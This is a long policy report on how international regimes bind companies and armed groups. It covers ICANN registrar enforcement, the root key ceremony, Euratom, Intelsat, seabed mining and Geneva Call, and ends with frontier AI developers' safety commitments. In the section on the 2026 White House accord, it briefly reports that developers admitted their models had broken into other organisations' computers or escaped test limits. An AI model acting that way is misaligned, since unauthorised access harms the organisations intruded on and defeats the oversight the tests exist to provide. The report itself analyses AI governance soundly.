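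The termination took effect on 11 September. Customers keep their domain names, which ICANN transfers to another registrar at no charge. NetBeacon's *What TrustName's Termination Tells Us About DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026) calls it the first termination over DNS abuse and says it shows the amendments "have teeth". But nearly five months passed between the first formal notice in April and Trustname's loss of accreditation, and a phishing site can do most of its damage in a day. Trustname paid no fine to its victims, and it could presumably still sell country domains or act as another registrar's reseller.

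Most cases end much earlier. In the two years to April 2026, ICANN opened nearly 530 investigations under the amendments and resolved more than 480, and these investigations helped to stop more than 25,000 abusive domains, according to NiceNIC's *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*. ICANN opened 192 of them in the first six months, then an average of about 113 every six months. Complaints have not fallen, however, and ICANN received 4,420 new abuse complaints in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026). CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* cautions that more complaints need not mean more abuse or stronger enforcement.

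ICANN sends fewer notices at each stage of enforcement. In March 2026 it sent registrars 141 first notices, 23 second notices, 8 third notices and 5 notices of breach, covering complaints of all kinds, and terminated no registrars (ICANN, 2026). Many registrars probably fix a problem once ICANN asks about it. ICANN can most easily terminate a registrar over facts that nobody can dispute. In April it ended the accreditations of seven registrars under common ownership for unpaid fees, but *Seven registrars get terminated* (Murphy, 2026) noted that none of them seemed to have any domains left.

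### Signing the root in front of witnesses

ICANN checks registrars by asking for their records. It lets outsiders watch its own most sensitive job, which is looking after the key that protects the root zone from forgery.

Since 2010 the root zone has carried digital signatures. A computer that knows the public half of the root key can check that an answer from the root is genuine. Verisign uses a "zone signing key" to sign the root zone, and ICANN uses the "key signing key" to sign Verisign's key. According to ICANN's *Inside the Room*, if someone misused ICANN's key, users could be sent to malicious sites without realising it.

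ICANN keeps its key inside tamper-resistant devices at two guarded sites, in California and Virginia. About four times a year, people gather at one of them for a ceremony:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file with the keys it wants signed for the next quarter.
2. ICANN staff open the secure room and the safes. Inside one safe are locked boxes with the smart cards that activate the device.
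3. Outside security experts, whom ICANN calls trusted community representatives, open the boxes with their own keys. Each site has seven of these experts, and the device needs cards from at least three.
4. An ICANN employee starts a laptop that has no hard drive and reads out a short code calculated from Verisign's file. Verisign's representative confirms that it matches the file the company sent.
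5. The device signs the keys. Witnesses follow a printed script throughout and write down any departure from it.

Staff can reach the cards only with the help of the outsiders, who need staff to enter the room. Verisign staff and external auditors also attend, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Anyone else can watch online. After the ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026, ICANN published the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the computer logs and a copy of the laptop's operating system, all listed in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

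At the August ceremony, staff also prepared for a rare change of the root key itself, making some signatures for going ahead and others for backing out. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, expected most people to notice nothing but warned that AI-written software with its own DNS settings might run into trouble. According to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN switched keys on 11 October and reported four days later that the change had gone to plan, though it was looking into reports of some affected systems. ICANN will revoke the old key in January 2027.

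The witnesses can be confident because they have to watch only one key and a few hours of work, with every step agreed beforehand. They do not check the contents of the root zone, which Verisign signs between ceremonies, but the file is public and anyone can inspect it for a suspicious change. The arrangement also depends on people being able to travel. In April 2020, during the pandemic, several representatives mailed their keys to ICANN staff, relying on cameras and trust for some of the security that locks normally provide. They watched by video while the staff produced nine months' worth of signatures.

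### Ukraine asks ICANN to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote to ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, asking ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic equivalent) and .su (left over from the Soviet Union). He also asked it to help cancel the security certificates of Russian websites and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. He argued that this would hinder Russian propaganda and push people towards reliable information (Fedorov, 2022).

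Marby refused within days. In a letter quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask*, he wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that its mission did not include punishment, "regardless of the provocations". For country domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised people in the country concerned. Marby argued that acting on one country's request against another would permanently damage trust in the system. The body that allocates internet addresses in Europe turned down a similar request.

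ICANN did not issue the certificates and could not have cancelled them. It did run the root servers on Fedorov's list, but closing them would have achieved little, since Russian computers could have queried others. With Verisign's help, ICANN was technically able to remove .ru from the root zone, but it chose not to. Removing it would have cut off Russian hospitals and independent journalists along with the propaganda, and a 2019 Russian law had already provided for a national substitute for the DNS.

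The refusal is consistent with ICANN's treatment of Trustname, which had signed a contract requiring it to act on phishing reports. Russia had made no commitments to ICANN, and no rule allowed ICANN to punish a country for a war.

### American law, industry money and the United Nations

Marby could promise neutrality on ICANN's behalf, but ICANN is a Californian corporation and has to obey American courts and sanctions. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran asked a US court to let them seize .ir. An appeal court refused in August 2016, largely because seizure would harm other people who relied on the domain. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block the sale of the company that runs .org to a private equity firm, and ICANN blocked it about two weeks later. ICANN's defenders reply that every organisation has to be based somewhere, and that Californian law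 lets the Empowered Community take the board to court. That is a fair answer, but other countries still have to rely on American judges and politicians to show restraint.

Critics also complain that ICANN gets most of its income from the registries and registrars it is supposed to police. In 2026 it approved Verisign's plan to cancel about 22,000 personal domains of the form firstname.lastname.name. Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört* points out that ICANN assessed only security, stability and competition, and never considered whether a registry may end a whole class of existing registrations. Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's own security committee and the owner of one of the domains, asked it to reconsider, warning that a stranger could register the freed-up surname and receive the previous owner's email. Verisign dropped the cancellations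 in November after what one owner called "a long and expensive battle" (Tsai 2026, *name Termination*). ICANN can point out that its procedures gave the owners a way to object, but the decision to back down was Verisign's.

Governments complain that they have too little say in ICANN, while some in the industry have feared that they would have too much. In 2014 ICANN proposed that its board should need a two-thirds vote to reject governments' advice. CircleID's *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called this a "governmental veto". In 2016 ICANN settled on 60 percent, which means ten votes on a full board instead of eleven. Governments do sometimes get their way. Murphy (2024) reported that the board planned to accept their advice to ban private auctions between rival applicants for new domains. Governments can also regulate a registrar through national law, whatever ICANN decides.

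Some states, including China and Russia, have long wanted the UN or another intergovernmental body to have more control. They could press for this during the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, a summit at which governments argued over ICANN in 2003 and 2005. The General Assembly adopted the review's outcome on 17 December 2025 in resolution A/RES/80/173, according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*. The outcome reaffirmed the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, technical experts and civil society groups take part alongside governments, and made the UN's Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*. The forum hosts discussions and has no authority over ICANN.

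Many disagreements remained, but nobody called a vote, according to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records continuing tension between this model and state sovereignty, and puts the next review in 2035. States that dislike ICANN's position have tolerated it for another decade without approving of it.

### Why ICANN could take over

Anyone can publish an alternative root zone, and several groups have tried. Few people use them, because a web address is of little use if it works for only some of the people who type it. Registrars therefore accept ICANN's terms to reach the root that everybody else uses, and governments that resent a Californian non-profit's role mostly keep using that root for the same reason. The companies that signed the private security code had no similar need to join the association that oversees it.

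Control of the single root gave ICANN its leverage, but it would have given a government department the same leverage. ICANN also needed the United States to give up its role. The Commerce Department had planned to do so since 1998 but took eighteen years, partly because the contract cost it little and giving it up was unpopular in Congress. It could end its role by letting the contract expire, without negotiating a treaty. It had ruled out a handover to any other government, and ICANN stayed under American law. The department also kept a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the price of .com names.

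## Has an international regime ever bound companies or armed groups directly?

International regimes have bound companies and armed groups directly, but only in a few fields. Domain name registrars answer to ICANN, a private body not based on a treaty. Nuclear operators in the European Union have treaty duties to an international body that can inspect and punish them. From 1973 to 2001, governments and telephone companies jointly owned a satellite system under a treaty and a linked agreement. Companies that explore the deep seabed hold contracts with an international authority, and some armed groups have signed a ban on landmines in their own name.

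| Arrangement | Who signs | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | States | States and nuclear operators | The European Commission's inspectors | Sanctions on the operator, from a warning to the loss of its nuclear material |
| Intelsat, 1973–2001 | States sign a treaty; they or their telephone bodies sign a second agreement | Both groups | Intelsat's Board of Governors | Suspension, then expulsion |
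| Deep-seabed mining | States sign a treaty; companies sign contracts | Both groups | The International Seabed Authority and the sponsoring state | Fines, or loss of the contract |
| Geneva Call's landmine pledge | The armed group and Geneva Call | The armed group | Geneva Call and its partners | Bad publicity |

### Nuclear operators under Euratom

Six European states founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. All EU countries now belong to it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, acts on its behalf.

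Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), anyone who runs a plant that uses nuclear material must declare the plant's basic technical features to the Commission. Operators must also keep records that account for the material and produce them when the Commission asks. They deal with the Commission directly and tell their own government what they have sent it.

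Inspectors have access "at all times" to the places, data and people they need. A government can send officials along, as long as they don't delay the inspection. If an operator turns the inspectors away, the Commission applies to the president of the EU's Court of Justice, who has three days to decide whether to order the inspection. When waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. Once either has issued an order, the national authorities must get the inspectors in.

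The treaty lists four sanctions for operators, in order of severity. The Commission can issue a warning, withdraw benefits such as financial help, put the company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material. It cannot impose a fine. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium under its safeguards, and operators only have a right to use them. Material that a state is processing for military use, or has stored at a military site for that purpose, is exempt from the safeguards.

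### The Advanced Nuclear Fuels case

On 8 May 1990, workers at Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company with about 200 employees in Lingen, Germany, left a pallet outside near the store for empty containers and forgot about it. The pallet's two containers still held three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kilograms. Three days later another employee loaded the pallet along with 72 empty containers bound for the parent company in Richland, in the United States. The employee in charge noticed the radioactivity labels, assumed the containers were empty, and replaced the labels with ones for empty containers.

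The uranium travelled by ordinary lorry to Luxembourg and by cargo plane to Seattle. Staff in Richland found it on 15 May during a routine radiation check. The seals showed that nobody had removed any, and the German company told the Commission the next day.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990 relating to a procedure* (1990) accepted that nobody had meant to divert the uranium. The company's annual stocktaking had shown a discrepancy of only about 0.1 percent. But the company had exported nuclear material without notice, and its records had stopped matching what it held. The Commission considered a warning too mild and imposed the full four months of administration, limited to safeguards. The administrators could read any document and give any instruction to managers or staff. They had to check the company's internal rules, amend them if necessary, and make sure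 people followed them.

The treaty requires the Commission to agree on the administrators with the company's home state. Germany agreed in a letter of 15 August, according to the European Commission (1990), and the administrators started on 21 August.

Advanced Nuclear Fuels appealed on 6 October. Under the Euratom treaty, an appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court of Justice orders otherwise, and the Commission asked for such an order in November. The Court granted it on 7 December (*Order of the Court*, 1990), two weeks before the administration was due to end. By then the company had said it did not mind the administrators staying. A company that objected could have used the appeal to keep them out for some time.

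The Court of Justice ruled on the appeal itself in January 1993. As the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency summarised the judgment, the company made three arguments and lost on all of them:

- It said that an accidental export was not a serious violation. The judges replied that the Commission had been unable to tell how much nuclear material the company held, which is what the rules exist to prevent.
- It said that the breach was over and that it had already changed its procedures. The judges found nothing in the treaty that limited sanctions to continuing breaches.
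- It said that the sanction was excessive, since inspectors could have checked its accounts and the administrators had ended up making only some recommendations. The judges answered that administrators, unlike inspectors, can impose changes against the managers' will.

The company had a reasonable case on the third point. It had cooperated from the start, and its new procedures took effect the day the Commission imposed the sanction. But the judges noted that nobody had shown those procedures would have satisfied the Commission if the company had been left to act on its own.

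The Commission was more lenient with the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, over its site at Dounreay in Scotland. Inspectors had repeatedly found unrecorded transfers at a plant that recovered uranium from scrap. In November 1991 a stocktaking showed a large gap between the recorded uranium and the uranium on site. The operator reported the gap, shut the plant and began an inquiry, and most of the gap disappeared when staff cleaned out the equipment and counted again. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992 relating to a procedure* (1992) gave the Authority only a warning, with reports to follow once the plant restarted. It explains that a closed plant could not repeat the failures. The Authority had arguably ignored more warning signs at Dounreay than Advanced Nuclear Fuels had at Lingen, but it found the problem itself, while Advanced Nuclear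 Fuels learned of its missing uranium from its parent company's radiation check.

Kilb (2015), in *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, writes that the only comparable powers in Europe are the Commission's in competition law. Nobody has detected a major diversion of nuclear material since the treaty took effect in 1958, and Kilb, who worked for Euratom, attributes this to these powers. That is a good record, but most European operators sell fuel or electricity and would have had little reason to divert nuclear material.

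Euratom's operators meet half of the definition of a direct party. They answer to an international body for a breach, with no state in between, but they never agreed to do so, because their governments signed the treaty. European law allows a treaty to impose duties directly on companies, whereas most treaties leave that to national statutes. Other groups of states could write a similar treaty, but they would have to trust a common executive and court with powers over their companies.

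### Intelsat's two agreements

In the early 1960s the United States was ready to build a worldwide satellite telephone system but had difficulty choosing who should sign on its behalf. In most countries a government ministry owned the telephone system, but in the United States private companies did. In 1962 Congress had created another company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to run satellite links. Ordinary treaties are open only to states, so a treaty alone would have left out the company that would do most of the work.

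The solution was a two-level agreement establishing INTELSAT, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization. Governments first tried it in an interim form in 1964, and the permanent version opened for signature in August 1971. In that version, states became parties to a treaty. Each state then either signed a second document, the Operating Agreement, or designated a "telecommunications entity, public or private" to sign it. The United States designated Comsat. The treaty could take effect only after the states needed to bring it into force, or the entities they had designated, had also signed the Operating Agreement.

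Signatories such as Comsat, a private company, undertook to fulfil their obligations under both agreements, so Comsat had accepted duties written in a treaty. The state did not guarantee a signatory's conduct, and domestic law governed relations between the two.

The signatories owned the system in proportion to how much they used it. One that accounted for 10 percent of the traffic charges normally had a 10 percent investment share and supplied 10 percent of new capital. Even a signatory that didn't use the system held at least 0.05 percent. If someone won a damages claim against Intelsat and insurance left $20 million unpaid, a signatory with a 10 percent share owed $2 million of it. Signatories could not sue Intelsat or each other over faulty or delayed service.

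Three bodies made the decisions. States met every two years in an Assembly of Parties to consider general policy, with one vote each. Signatories held their own yearly meeting, also with one vote each. The Board of Governors ran the satellites, and its votes followed investment shares, with some adjustments to stop one large owner from dominating.

If the board had 20 governors and one represented a signatory with half the votes, the treaty would cap that governor's share at 40 percent and divide the other 10 percentage points equally among the remaining 19. Without unanimity, an important decision would need at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, so the large signatory would have to persuade at least three others. It would also need three allies to block a decision, because any 17 governors could pass one whatever their shares. These rules mattered to Comsat,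 which had held more than half of the shares under the interim arrangement.

A signatory that failed to pay its contribution for three months automatically lost its rights but kept its obligations. After three more months, the other signatories could vote to expel it. For other breaches, the board gave the signatory notice and three months to fix the problem, and could then suspend it and recommend expulsion. The state that had designated an expelled company had to take its place, designate another, or leave. If the state left, its company had to leave too.

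If signatories could not settle a legal dispute with each other or with Intelsat within a reasonable time, it went to a three-member arbitration tribunal whose decisions were binding. A state could join any case that involved its signatory. But a dispute between a state and a signatory went to arbitration only if both agreed, so Comsat could not force a foreign government to arbitrate.

The arrangement worked for almost three decades and is the best precedent for a private company as a direct party, but its obligations were easier to check than most security commitments. The board could see from its own accounts whether a signatory had paid, and from its own satellites whether a ground station was causing interference, so nobody had to search Comsat's premises for hidden violations.

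### Why Intelsat's arrangement ended

Intelsat's members originally needed it because very few organisations could build and launch communications satellites. The treaty also gave it some protection from competitors. A state or signatory that wanted to use a separate satellite system for international public services first had to consult the Assembly of Parties, to avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but the Assembly could only make recommendations.

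In 1984 President Reagan declared that international satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the American national interest. PanAmSat, a private company, launched its first satellite in 1988, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic telephone cable opened the same year. The new competitors complained, with some justice, that Intelsat paid little tax, had legal immunities, and was owned by the same national telephone companies that decided whose satellites to use.

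Many of Intelsat's signatories also wanted a company that could raise money and make decisions faster. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. The member states approved the change that year, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new commercial company, in which the signatories received shares. A small intergovernmental body remained to check that the company kept serving poor and remote countries.

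States and companies dismantled the two-level agreement because they could get satellite links without it, not because of a serious breach. The member with the largest share pushed hardest for the change.

### Mining companies and the International Seabed Authority

The deep seabed beyond national waters holds large fields of potato-sized nodules rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states and companies can claim them only through the International Seabed Authority (ISA), an intergovernmental organisation in Jamaica.

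A company that wants to explore for nodules first finds a member state to sponsor it, then signs a contract with the ISA. It agrees to ISA control over its activities, annual reports, and inspections aboard its ships. Its sponsor must supervise it with due diligence, as the tribunal's judges explained in their 2011 opinion. If the sponsor withdraws, the company must find another or lose the contract. About thirty exploration contracts exist, some with governments or state-owned bodies.

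The International Seabed Authority (ISA) can fine a contractor in proportion to the violation. It can suspend or end the contract only if the contractor commits "serious, persistent and wilful" violations of the contract's basic terms despite warnings, or ignores a binding ruling. Except in an emergency, the ISA must wait until the contractor has had a reasonable chance to use its legal remedies.

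Either party to a seabed mining contract can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. If they disagree only about what the contract means, either can usually send the dispute to commercial arbitration instead. Member states must enforce the chamber's decisions as they would a judgment of their own highest court. That gives a mining company a stronger forum than the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had in 1951, when only Britain could bring its case and failed to get it heard. But contractors have brought the chamber few disputes since its first and best-known opinion in 2011, and nobody knows how well it would handle a company determined to resist.

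### The Metals Company looks for another way in

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has two subsidiaries with ISA contracts in the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Nauru sponsors one of them, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsors the other. The contracts allow exploration but not commercial mining. The ISA has spent years negotiating rules for commercial mining, and in 2021 Nauru used a clause in the treaty that gave the ISA two years to finish them. The ISA missed the July 2023 deadline.

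In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that it would seek permission to mine the international seabed from the United States, which has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea. A 1980 US law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine beyond national waters. Congress meant the law as a stopgap until the country joined a suitable treaty. On 24 April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits, and five days later the company's American subsidiary applied, partly for areas that its sister companies held under ISA contracts.

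The ISA's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, objected that no state could authorise this alone. In July 2025 the ISA's governing council asked its legal and technical experts to examine whether contractors were meeting their obligations. NOAA continued with the application. In January 2026 it held public hearings and changed its rules to let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company quickly filed a combined application for a larger area.

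Both sides have a serious argument. The company had spent more than a decade exploring under ISA contracts, and the ISA had still not finished the rules for mining licences. The United States regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas that it never gave up. The ISA and many of its members reply that the ban on private claims has become customary law and binds everyone. No court has settled the question, and the United States has not accepted the chamber's jurisdiction.

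The company's structure makes enforcement even harder. NORI has a contract with the ISA, but the applicant in Washington is a separate legal entity that made no commitments to the ISA. To punish NORI, the ISA would have to show that NORI itself broke its contract, perhaps by sharing survey data with its sister company or helping it in some other way. Even then, the harshest penalty is to cancel a contract that the group may no longer need. The contract was signed in 2011 for 15 years, so its first term ran only until July 2026.

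Nauru signed a revised agreement with the company in June 2025, when it could have threatened to withdraw its sponsorship. This is understandable for a small island state that hopes to earn money from mining, but it shows how little a sponsor may add when it shares the company's interests.

The route through Washington has drawbacks, however. The ship that collected nodules in the company's 2022 trial belongs to Allseas, a Swiss-based contractor, and a Japanese smelter has processed a large sample. Switzerland and Japan are members of the ISA, and the convention bars members from recognising claims made outside its rules. The ISA cannot force the two governments to act on that duty, but if they did, the company would need a new ship and smelter, and perhaps new customers.

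### Armed groups and Geneva Call

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines. Only states can join it, although rebel groups lay many of the mines. In 2000 campaigners in Switzerland founded Geneva Call, a private organisation that invites armed groups to make a similar promise by signing a Deed of Commitment.

A leader of the armed group signs the deed with Geneva Call, and the government of the canton of Geneva signs as its custodian. The group accepts a total ban on using, making, storing or transferring the mines, including homemade devices that a victim sets off. It promises to order its commanders to comply and to punish those who don't. It agrees to provide information and to allow visits and inspections wherever mines may be present. Governments worry that signing could make rebels look like a state, so under its terms the deed does not change the group's legal status.

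More than 50 armed groups have signed the landmine deed, though many of them have since dissolved, merged or joined a government. The Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara, signed in 2005 and destroyed about 20,500 stored mines in front of outside observers between 2006 and 2019. Observers can count the mines that explode, but they have to rely on the group's word and what they can learn on visits to judge whether any remain hidden. Still, the Polisario Front gave up a large number of weapons even though its opponent, Morocco, had not joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

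Violations are harder to count. The Philippine army accused the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, an early signatory, of laying mines during fighting in 2008 and 2009. Geneva Call sent a team to investigate in November 2009, with both sides' agreement, but the team reached no firm finding on who was responsible. Turkey repeatedly accused the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which signed in 2006, of using mines that victims set off. The PKK answered that its fighters detonated their devices by remote control, which the deed allows. To tell which kind of device was used, investigators need to see the site soon after an explosion, and in Turkey they could not do that without the government's consent.

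If a group breaks its promise, Geneva Call can talk to its leaders, press for discipline, and finally publish its findings. It cannot fine anyone, and no court or arbitrator hears disputes over a deed. Publicity matters most to groups that hope to govern one day and want foreign governments to take them seriously. A group that makes its name through attacks on civilians has much less to lose and would probably not sign.

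On paper, these armed groups are closer to being direct parties than Euratom's operators, because they chose their obligations, signed in their own name, and answer to the other signatory with no state in between. Their commitments are also much harder to enforce than the operators' obligations.

### Employers and workers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, gives private bodies a vote on the text of treaties that do not bind them. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government picks the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, and all four vote independently. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes. Employers can be outvoted, but if they all opposed a convention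 and every worker delegate supported it, it would need five-sixths of the government votes to pass, assuming full attendance and no abstentions. In 2019 a convention against violence and harassment at work passed by 439 votes to 7, with 30 abstentions. A convention binds only the states that ratify it. Employers' and workers' organisations can file complaints against a government that breaks a convention it has ratified, but employers can be held to account only under national law.

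### What the direct obligations depended on

A state had a formal role in each company's arrangement. Germany helped to choose the administrators at Lingen, the United States designated Comsat, and Nauru sponsored NORI. The international body could turn to that state if the company failed, but this helped little when the state sided with the company. Armed groups had no such state, which is one reason Geneva Call has so few options after a breach.

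The companies could also challenge decisions in court. Advanced Nuclear Fuels lost its case, but the judges were independent of both the company and the Commission. A company is more likely to accept an international body's power over it if it can challenge the body's decisions. However, an appeal can also delay a penalty until it no longer matters.

The most important condition was probably that the company needed something it could get only by taking part. A fuel plant in the EU has never been able to lawfully obtain or keep enriched uranium outside Euratom's safeguards. Comsat needed Intelsat until other satellites and cables became available. The Metals Company needed the ISA to secure its claim to the nodules until the United States offered to recognise one. Both companies could lose interest in their agreements without breaking them, so the penalties for a breach did little to keep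 them in.

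## What have frontier AI developers signed, and who holds them to it?

Since 2023, frontier AI developers have signed pledges to governments, agreements with government testing institutes, and a European code of practice. They have also written their own safety policies. The European Union and California have passed laws that turn some of these promises into legal duties. Unlike seabed miners, the developers have no contracts with an international body that can fine them.

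| Instrument | Who signs | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | The companies, by their word | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | The companies, by their word | Nobody in particular | Bad publicity |
| White House accord, 2026 | Six companies and the US president | The companies, by their word | An auditor that each company hires, and a committee of its own board | No stated penalty |
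| EU code of practice, 2025 | Companies that choose to | Under the AI Act, every company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, signatory or not | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or an order to withdraw the model |
| Testing agreements | A company and the US or UK institute | Both, loosely | The institute | The institute cannot block a release |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Nobody, since it is a statute | Developers of the largest models | State officials, mainly through company reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
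| A developer's own safety policy | The company alone | The company, until it changes the policy | Its own staff and board | Bad publicity, or a penalty where a law such as California's applies |

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

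Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. A company might protect its weights well and have good reasons not to disclose how, so the low score is better evidence of poor disclosure than of poor security. Still, other governments can hardly rely on protection they cannot see.

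Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety policy by February 2025 that defined which risks it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This was a much stronger commitment than any made in 2023, although each company set its own limits.

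By the spring of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a policy, according to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded those twelve against practices in other industries where failures can kill people. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish the safety documentation until weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

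In November 2026, governments declared in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) that no state, company or international organisation could manage the risks of frontier models alone. They also credited AI companies with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump hosted the heads of large American technology companies for lunch at the White House. Several of them had recently admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers or otherwise escaped the limits of a test. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of unauthorised access (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

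Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a short document with the president that day. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, and the White House has since listed SpaceX as the signatory. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have four layers of control:

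1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that a model will hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
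4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

Press reports gave the document two names. Some called it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general. Others, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are almost certainly the same document, because the reports describe the same signatories, four layers and remark that it may one day make sense to put these steps into law.

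Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch. Both companies develop their own models and run many of the data centres that other developers use. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, then circulated a draft before the lunch. Nvidia's Jensen Huang reportedly gathered support for it and, along with administration officials, helped shape the wording.

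Chemical companies also helped write the rules for their industry, but government negotiators set the limits on inspections. The White House accord has no inspectors, and a company that would be subject to it wrote the first draft.

### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball noted that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The text set no penalties or dates. Trump told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are complex. He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*.

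The accord could still have some legal effect. American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, so a developer that advertised an independent audit and never commissioned one might face a lawsuit. The Federal Trade Commission would be the obvious agency to sue. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball pointed out, left out the commission. A state attorney general could also sue. Either would struggle with the accord's text, which is under 400 words long according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), because many different arrangements could pass for "robust internal controls".

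Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, welcomed the accord in many respects but thought it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

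In its favour, the accord got six fierce competitors to accept outside audits in principle when Congress could not agree on a law. The text also anticipates regulation, so the companies that signed it had presumably not ruled regulation out altogether.

### The first deadlines

Dates came on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

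| Step | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee | January 2027 |

The companies will only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording reproduced in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

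AI developers must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which could work well if the auditors help to improve the standards. But auditors of private security firms have a published standard to apply, such as PSC.1, and an accreditation agency supervises them. AI developers will choose and pay their auditors, and apparently write the internal standards too. The developers have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices, which raises questions of competition law.

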